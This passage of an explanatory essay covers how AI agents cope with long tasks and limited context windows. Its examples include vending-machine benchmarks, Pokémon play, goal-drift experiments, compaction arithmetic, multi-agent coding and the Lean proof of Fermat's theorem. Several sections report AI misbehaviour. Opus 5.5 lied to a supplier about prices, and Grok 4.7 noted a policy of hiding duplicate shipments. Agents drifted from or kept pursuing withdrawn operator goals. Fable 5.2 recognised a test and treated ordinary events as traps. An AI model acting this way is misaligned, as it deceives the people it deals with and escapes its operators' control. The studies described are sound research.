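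That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose average and worst scores are identical, which suggests that it completed only one run. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81, and five of them stopped selling between 2 and 15 days after the window filled. But the higher figure doesn't show that a full window causes failure either, because an agent that does little each day takes more simulated days both to fill its window and to go wrong.

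A full window could also do harm by making the agent forget. Once the window is full, the oldest messages start to drop out, and if the agent lost something important this way, we would expect a breakdown some weeks later. The comparison of dates is therefore evidence against long input as the cause, but not against forgetting.

The transcripts are more convincing evidence. The email that agents misread was only a few days old, and for eight of the nine models the window held at least a month of history, so the email was still in context when they misread it. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a window of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, but results varied so much between runs that this is only weak evidence. The notes tools didn't help much either. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read any of them back.

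### A full year with newer models

Andon Labs has since replaced the test with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a run lasts a simulated year and the score is the final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. Because of these changes, the scores can't be compared with those above.

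| Model | Average final balance, rounded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,000 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

Opus 4.6 was the leader as recently as February, when Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported its score. The article also describes how GPT-5.1 trusted suppliers too much and paid one that had gone out of business. Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and show no decline, so the collapses of early 2025 are not typical of today's leading models. But Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in a year, nearly four times the best average so far.

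A larger window probably isn't responsible for the progress. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a third-party summary, describes a 69,000-token window, with software that trims the history automatically. If that is right, the agent can use only about a fifteenth of a million-token window, and it gets through a year of trading using trimmed history and notes.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from better coherence. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a test with several vending sites, points out that final outcomes give little information about why an agent succeeds or fails. Andon Labs also credits the top models with finding good prices, and an agent could earn more by haggling better without being more coherent.

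新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese article on the test, reports that Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. The model recognised the test and remembered details from the original paper. It suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were traps, ordered too little to get wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to this caution, and 新智元 also mentions poor memory.

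The newest models pursue profit for the whole year, but some do so dishonestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda, then told a competitor that it was paying $1.00. The competitor matched the invented price. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers into its notes, which can preserve bad habits as well as good ones.

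Success in a simulation may not carry over to a real business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent and run real businesses. In early December, the businesses listed on the benchmark's page had at most a handful of sales each, and all were losing money. One that printed funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so it is too early to judge the models by these results.

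### Gemini plays Pokémon

Pokémon Blue, a Game Boy game from the 1990s, takes thousands of actions to finish. The player explores a map, trains a team of creatures, solves mazes and defeats a series of opponents. The player has to prepare for some obstacles far in advance. To cut down a tree that blocks the way, for instance, the player has to obtain a move called Cut, catch a Pokémon that can learn the move, add that Pokémon to the team and teach it Cut.

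In March 2025 Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt at the game. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), states that the model finished after 813 hours. A second run took 406.5 hours. Zhang kept changing the harness (the software around the model) during the first run but left it alone in the second. The second run also used a newer version of the model, so the faster time can't be attributed to any single change.

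The harness gave the model a great deal of help:

- It read the game's memory and described the screen in text. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, the model played about as well.
- It drew a map of every place the model had explored and counted the visits to each square.
- It replaced the record of recent actions with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns.
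- It kept a list of three main goals and several smaller ones, which the model could change.
- Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same context and criticised the play.
- Two more copies of Gemini, with special instructions, found routes and solved puzzles that involve pushing boulders.

Planning still depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, made much slower progress with the same harness and often couldn't find even simple routes. Gemini 2.5 Pro also stuck to long-term goals. After losing to an opponent who used water Pokémon, it spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon strong against water, and won the rematch.

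The million-token window was less useful than its size suggests. The model reasoned well with about 100,000 tokens of context, and the route-finder often worked with more than that. But when the main agent's context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat actions from its history rather than make new plans. The report calls this observation anecdotal but takes it as a sign that finding information in a long text and reasoning over many steps are different abilities.

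They may well be, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was poor at both with very long inputs. On a hard version of MRCR, which asks for one of eight similar items, it scored 58% with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 16.4% with a million. The repetition could therefore have come from a general weakness with long texts. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on OpenAI's version of the test is not directly comparable, but it means the 100,000-token limit is a poor guide to what current models can do.

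Shortening the history can itself cause repetition. *DeLoop* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks that require many tool calls. The model got stuck in a loop in 29% of runs with the full history and 57.3% with a rolling summary. Using a summary with warnings about repeated actions only lowered the rate to 54%. These histories were only tens of thousands of tokens long, so the result doesn't contradict Google's. An agent may repeat itself because it sees too many of its old actions, or because a summary leaves out what it already tried.

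Summaries can also preserve false beliefs. In later remakes of the game, the player has to give a thirsty guard some tea, but Pokémon Blue has no such item. Gemini had apparently learned about the remakes in training, and it spent many hours looking for the tea. Google's report uses the term "context poisoning" for cases where an error gets into the summaries and the list of goals. Each new plan draws on these, so the error can take a very long time to remove. In the second run, Zhang told the model to play as if it had never seen the game, which seems to have prevented several such errors.

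Both failures came from a false belief about the situation. Gemini was still trying to win the game while it looked for tea, and Sonnet abandoned its business because it had wrongly concluded that there was no business left to run. A separate danger is that the model's goal changes.

### Whether the goal survives

Suppose the bank tells an agent to clear a backlog as fast as it can and then investigate disputed payments carefully, but the agent keeps rushing after the backlog is gone. It may have forgotten the instruction to be careful, in which case repeating it would help. It may be able to state the instruction correctly but still imitate the hundreds of quick decisions in its history. Or it may have adopted speed as its goal, and would say so if asked.

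Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a test of this kind, in which an agent manages investments for a fictional firm. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) might tell it to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. It then trades through a series of simulated quarters. News articles report that greener funds are struggling, and investors email to complain about low returns. The agent is given reasons to favour profit but is never ordered to change its goal. If it starts buying polluting stocks, it receives articles praising the decision.

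The researchers divided the stocks into those that fit the goal and those that fit the competing one. They compared the share of its available money that the agent put into the right stocks with its share in a baseline run without pressure:

drift = share in the baseline run − share under pressure

If the agent invests 80% of its money correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. Any improvement over the baseline counts as zero drift.

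When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits. A firmer prompt, which described the assigned goal as the agent's only goal and instructed it to ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift. The most effective messages appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pensioners.

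The researchers then made the task more like the bank's backlog. They told the agent to pursue profit first, as a means of reducing emissions later, and to switch to reducing emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens.

Drift grew with the length of this phase for all four models, even with the firm prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and even in the hardest version it only occasionally failed to sell some of its old ones. The agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at choosing new ones.

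### Forgetting, imitating or changing goals

To test whether the agents had forgotten an instruction far back in the context, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length, made up of one repeated token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the instruction alone explains little of the drift.

They then restored the messages the agent had received but replaced all its replies with a nonsense sentence. Drift increased with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that the agents were copying their own past behaviour. However, an agent that copies nonsense makes no trades and gets the maximum drift score whatever its goal is, so the result is more direct evidence of imitation than of drift toward profit. Most correlations with the models' original drift were also not statistically significant.

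At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal. Sonnet never named a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. These answers alone don't show whether GPT-4o mini had adopted a different goal or had looked at its recent trades and described what they had in common.

A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), repeated the pressure test on newer models over 30 quarters, gave them the goal of making profits, and found much less drift. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed essentially none.

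The models resisted drift less well when they had to continue another agent's work. The researchers gave each model the history of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, and let it manage the fund for ten more quarters. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B continued in the wrong direction. With reasoning, Gemini and Sonnet usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the right goal.

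An agent that names the right goal has not forgotten it and probably hasn't adopted another. In the version with a temporary first goal, many models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already owned. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agent to use its whole budget, including its current holdings. When a vaguer prompt left out that instruction, GPT-5-mini also failed to follow the goal fully, so some apparent drift is a misunderstanding of the instructions.

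Old behaviour can also keep an agent pursuing a goal that its operator has withdrawn. After the agents had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers changed the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning carried on as before. Sonnet with reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. A bank that changes an agent's instructions halfway through a job should check that the agent's decisions change too.

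Results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models recovered from GPT-4o mini's history here, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. (Many people would prefer an agent that drifted from this goal.)

These models are about a year old, and both studies used artificial choices between two clearly opposed goals. Even so, the experiments give the bank a reason to be careful when a strong model takes over from a cheap one, because the full transcript may pass on the cheap model's habits. A short handover with the goal, the current state of the work and the reasons for past decisions would leave out most of those habits, but it should also list what the first agent tried without success, so the second doesn't repeat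 it.

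## Programming projects that outlast the window

An agent working on a large programming project has to write handovers to itself repeatedly. Suppose the bank has an agent replace its old payments software. Over several days the agent reads code, changes it and runs tests. This could easily add up to ten million tokens, but the agent's window holds one million, so most of the project is outside the window at any moment. Agents now finish projects of this size and much larger ones.

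### Twelve summaries

Many coding agents rely on compaction. When the history fills a set share of the window, the software has the model summarise it, then starts a new window with the standing instructions and the summary. A useful summary contains what a good handover to another agent would, plus the next step.

Suppose the software compacts at 80% full, or 800,000 tokens, and each summary takes 20,000. The first window has room for 800,000 tokens of work. Later ones start with a summary already in them, so they have room for 780,000. If T is the total work in tokens, c the length at which the software compacts and s the length of a summary, the number of compactions is this figure, rounded down:

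(T − s) / (c − s) = (10,000,000 − 20,000) / (800,000 − 20,000) = 12.8

The agent therefore compacts 12 times. If each summary keeps a given detail with a probability of 0.95, a detail from the first window survives all 12 with a probability of:

0.95¹² = 0.54

The table repeats the calculation for other windows, with the same 80% rule and the same length of summary.

| Window in tokens | Compactions | Chance that an early detail survives |
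|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 71 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 54% |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 95% |

This may overstate the value of a longer window, because it assumes that surviving one summary doesn't make a detail more likely to survive the next. A detail important enough to include once will probably be included again. If half the details were certain to survive and the other half had a 90% chance each time, the first summary would still keep 95% of them, but 64% would survive all twelve.

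The agent can also reread the project's files, which matters more. A summary may drop the name of the function that checks account numbers, but the function is still in the code, and the agent can search for it. If rereading recovers nine in ten of the details that the summaries lost, the share lost for good falls from 46% to under 5%. Rereading a 10,000-token file costs only 8 cents on Claude Fable 5.2 at full price.

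Rereading can't recover anything that nobody wrote down. The code may show that the program rounds each payment before adding it to the total, but not that the auditors asked for this. An agent that has lost the reason may "fix" the rounding, much as Claude Code undid Patel's optimisation. An agent also won't reread anything unless it suspects that it has forgotten something.

### Notes, task lists and version history

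A notes file is the natural place for the auditors' request, because compaction doesn't alter it. A task list records which parts of the job are done, in progress or blocked. With the list, the agent doesn't have to keep track of its place in a long plan, which has been harder for models than carrying out the individual steps.

Programmers also keep a version history, usually with a program called Git, which stores every saved change with a date and a short explanation. An agent can use this history to check what it did yesterday and find the change that broke a test. It can then restore the code from before that change, although this doesn't fix a bad plan.

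Notes meant to work around a limited context window can grow until they fill it. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, has its agents record surprising findings in a "field guide" limited to a fixed number of lines, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Every new agent gets the guide at the start. Larger decisions go into shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision links to the document, and the compiler (the program that turns code into a form a computer can run) checks the link.

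### Helpers with empty windows

A helper agent can read a large amount of text and return a short report. The lead agent gives each helper a short assignment, the helper starts with an empty window, and only its report enters the lead's window. If 50 helpers each read 300,000 tokens of the bank's old code and write a 1,000-token report, the team reads 15 million tokens but the lead reads only 50,000. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes helpers that each have their own prompt, tools and line of search.

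Cursor thinks lone agents drift during long jobs because they have to track both the overall goal and the current task. It therefore uses planners, which split the goal into smaller and smaller tasks but write no code, and workers, which write code but don't plan. As a test, Cursor gave a team of these agents the 835-page manual of SQLite, a widely used database program, and had them write a new version in another programming language. The agents had no access to the original code, the internet or the test suite. With every combination of models that Cursor tried in this system, the new version passed the whole suite, which contains millions of queries.

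Splitting the context between agents creates a new way to lose information, because one agent may not know what another does. The Decoder reports that planners sometimes built the same idea in two places, in incompatible ways, without realising it. Cursor used the design documents to address this.

Anthropic has produced even larger demonstrations. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. They needed nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, so the average session cost about $10 and contributed about 50 lines to the finished program. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* reports that, more recently, over 1,000 agents worked for eight days on a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The system starts up on a laptop and has its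 own windows, file storage and network driver. Anthropic chose to publish these successes, so they show that such projects are possible but not how often they fail.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The best-documented project of this kind is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic reports that they took 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and generated about six billion tokens. The output alone would fill about 6,000 windows of a million tokens.

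The early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, moved them to Prove2Me, a platform he had built with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind Prove2Me, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

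Suppose theorem A follows from B and C, and B follows from D. An agent can write the proof of A before anybody has proved B or C, because Lean checks it against only the statements of B and C. The agent doesn't have to read their proofs, which might run to thousands of lines. Meanwhile, the platform lists C and D as open, and other agents work on them. Once they prove both, B and A immediately count as proved. In the real run, the whole theorem counted as proved within seconds of the last open statement being proved.

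Because of this arrangement, no agent needed to hold the whole project in its context window. Each needed only one statement, the statements below it and some idea of how to connect them.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. The lead agent had to organise the work itself with Git and a shared database. The table shows where each part of the plan was kept in the two runs.

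| Part of the plan | August run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Overall route | A published version of Wiles's proof | A list of 60 statements and a one-sentence sketch from Anthropic |
| What remained to be proved | Prove2Me's graph | The database |
| Priorities | The agents' shared plan and occasional remarks from Peng | The lead agent |
| Finished proofs | Files on Prove2Me | Files in Git |
| How to prove the current statement | Each agent's window | Each agent's window |

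Peng's remarks were brief, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

The agents were poor at judging how long work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, an agent finished a step in two hours and 16 minutes that the team had estimated would take weeks, mostly because a proof it had written two days earlier already contained the hard part. By then, that proof was more likely to be in the project's files than in the agent's context window. Wrong estimates did little harm because agents could work on anything the graph listed as open.

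The agents were much better at catching mistakes. Lean rejects a bad proof, but the rejection doesn't show whether the statement itself is false, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma because it had argued a case instead of calculating it. Another did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone spent time on a proof. By contrast, agents in the failed teams that Wang and colleagues studied mostly ignored the evidence of their mistakes.

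In the second run, the lead agent revised the plan as it learned more, according to a Russian report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). In the first ten minutes, the lead created five database tables for assigning tasks, publishing plans, sharing notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. It then divided the helpers into groups of 16 or 17. After 27 minutes, the helpers had proved three statements. The lead postponed 47 others that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved almost every helper to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes.

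The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it. They split it into 2,418 subtasks, nested up to ten levels deep, and proved it after 28.4 hours. This tree of subtasks was a plan, and it was stored in the database.

The second run had a newer model and a list of milestones, and it reused 47 proved lemmas from August, so its speed doesn't show that a general database is better than Prove2Me. The agents didn't have to discover the strategy in either run, because Wiles had already done that. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result. The runs are strong evidence that agents can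 carry out and extend a plan far larger than their windows, but weaker evidence that they could devise one from scratch.

### Code that gets worse with each change

The August proof was five times the size of Lean's main library of mathematics, and most of it could not have been added to the library in that form. The second run's proof was a seventh as long, so much of the first was probably unnecessary. An ugly proof is still valid, but in ordinary software, unnecessary code makes later changes harder.

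*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 36 programming problems that grow in stages. At each of 196 checkpoints, the specification changes and the agent has to extend the code it wrote earlier. The specification leaves the internal structure to the agent, so a poor early decision makes later stages harder. None of the 15 agents tested solved any problem from beginning to end, and the best passed 14.8% of the checkpoints.

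Even when the agents' code worked, it deteriorated as the projects went on. It was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source projects and twice as "eroded", which roughly means that its structure had decayed in ways that make it harder to change. The human projects also got worse, but less often and by less.

An agent rereads its code to recover details it has lost, so bloated code takes up more of its context window. If 2.3 times as verbose meant 2.3 times as long, payments software that could have taken up 400,000 tokens would take up 920,000, nearly filling a million-token window. Rereading would then be slower and less reliable than assumed in the calculation for the payments project. A longer window would hold more of the code but wouldn't make the agent design it better.

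These results are from March, before the current frontier models, and the pass rate has very likely improved. The Fermat agents also had advantages that most programmers lack. A mathematical statement fully defines what its proof must establish, while a test suite covers only the cases that somebody thought of. If the bank's tests never include a refund to a closed account, an agent can break those refunds and still pass every test.

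### Twenty-seven hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the size of the tasks that agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, or estimates how long they would take, and has the agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to the agents' successes and failures, which can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

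METR (2026) had already explained in January that the horizon measures how much human labour an AI can replace, not how long an agent can concentrate, and that AIs usually finish much faster than people do. An agent might complete a task that takes a person 27 hours in one hour.

The horizon doesn't measure context length either. Epoch AI estimates that a person reads and thinks roughly 100,000 tokens in a working day. At that rate, 27 hours of work is about 340,000 tokens, or about a third of a common window. An agent may use far more tokens than a person, especially if it reads long test results, or far fewer if it already knows the answer. It may also compact its history several times. A model's horizon could therefore double with no change to its window.

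A 50% chance of success is also too low for most businesses. If b were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% chance on tasks of up to 6.75 hours, and a 98% chance only on tasks of up to 33 minutes. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at 98% or above, but its curve is not flexible enough to give reliable estimates at that level. Estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks of each length.

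The estimates were very imprecise earlier in the year because METR had few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026.

METR has since added much longer tasks, and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

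Agents do less well on the everyday work of an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a horizon of a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's figure. This estimate is very rough because it uses only two points, but the gap is too large to be explained by the fit.

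Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly misrepresents what AI can do in real work. That goes too far, since METR has always described its tasks as self-contained, and OpenAI's success rate for the shorter tasks doubled between March and October. METR's testers bring no prior knowledge of the project, so the task has to include everything they need, whereas a researcher at OpenAI knows why the team abandoned last month's approach. Success at OpenAI varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The bank should expect its agents to do worse on its own payments software than on a test with similar code, unless somebody has written down what its programmers know.

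### Changing the set-up but not the model

A new agent often comes with a new model, a longer window and better tools, so its success can't show which of them mattered. @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？* describes a study in which the AI company Cohere kept the model fixed. Agents had to recreate 200 programs that they could run but whose code they couldn't read. The score is the average percentage of hidden tests that an agent's copies passed, and every agent in the table used GPT-5.6 Sol.

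| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| One agent, minimal instructions | 52.1 |
| Team, minimal instructions | 61.8 |
| One agent, told to investigate and plan, then build, then check | 57.7 |
| Team, same three stages, helpers used in all of them | 63.1 |
| Team, same three stages, helpers used only to investigate and plan | 63.6 |

ODSC's *Scaling Inference Compute with Coding Agent Teams* presents the study as a test of whether a team of agents can get around the limits of a single context window, which fills with files, test results and logs until the model's attention suffers. The scores only partly support the idea that the team did better because it had more windows. Better instructions alone raised the single agent's score by 5.6 points, more than half of the team's original lead.

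Helpers were just as useful when they only investigated and planned, and this cost about half as much as using them throughout ($249 versus $510 for all 200 programs). Cohere's explanation is that each investigating helper ran the original program about seven times, so a larger team learned more about how it behaved. Helpers who wrote code didn't add to this knowledge. The team seems to have done better mainly because it learned more, although the lead might have struggled to fit all that investigation into its own window.

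A team of Sol agents cost four to seven times as much as one agent, and a single agent might also have done better with that larger budget. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that a single agent would often do better than the teams people build, and that some companies have spent months building elaborate teams before finding that a better prompt for one agent was enough.

Tests that change only the history give mixed results. Summaries made results somewhat worse on Bajaj's database questions and in *DeLoop*, while GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window in the simulated shop. But each of these histories either would fit in a million-token window many times over or came from a weak model. The bank could run a more relevant test on its own payments project by giving the same agent the same tasks with compaction at 200,000 tokens and at 800,000, each with and without a notes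 file.
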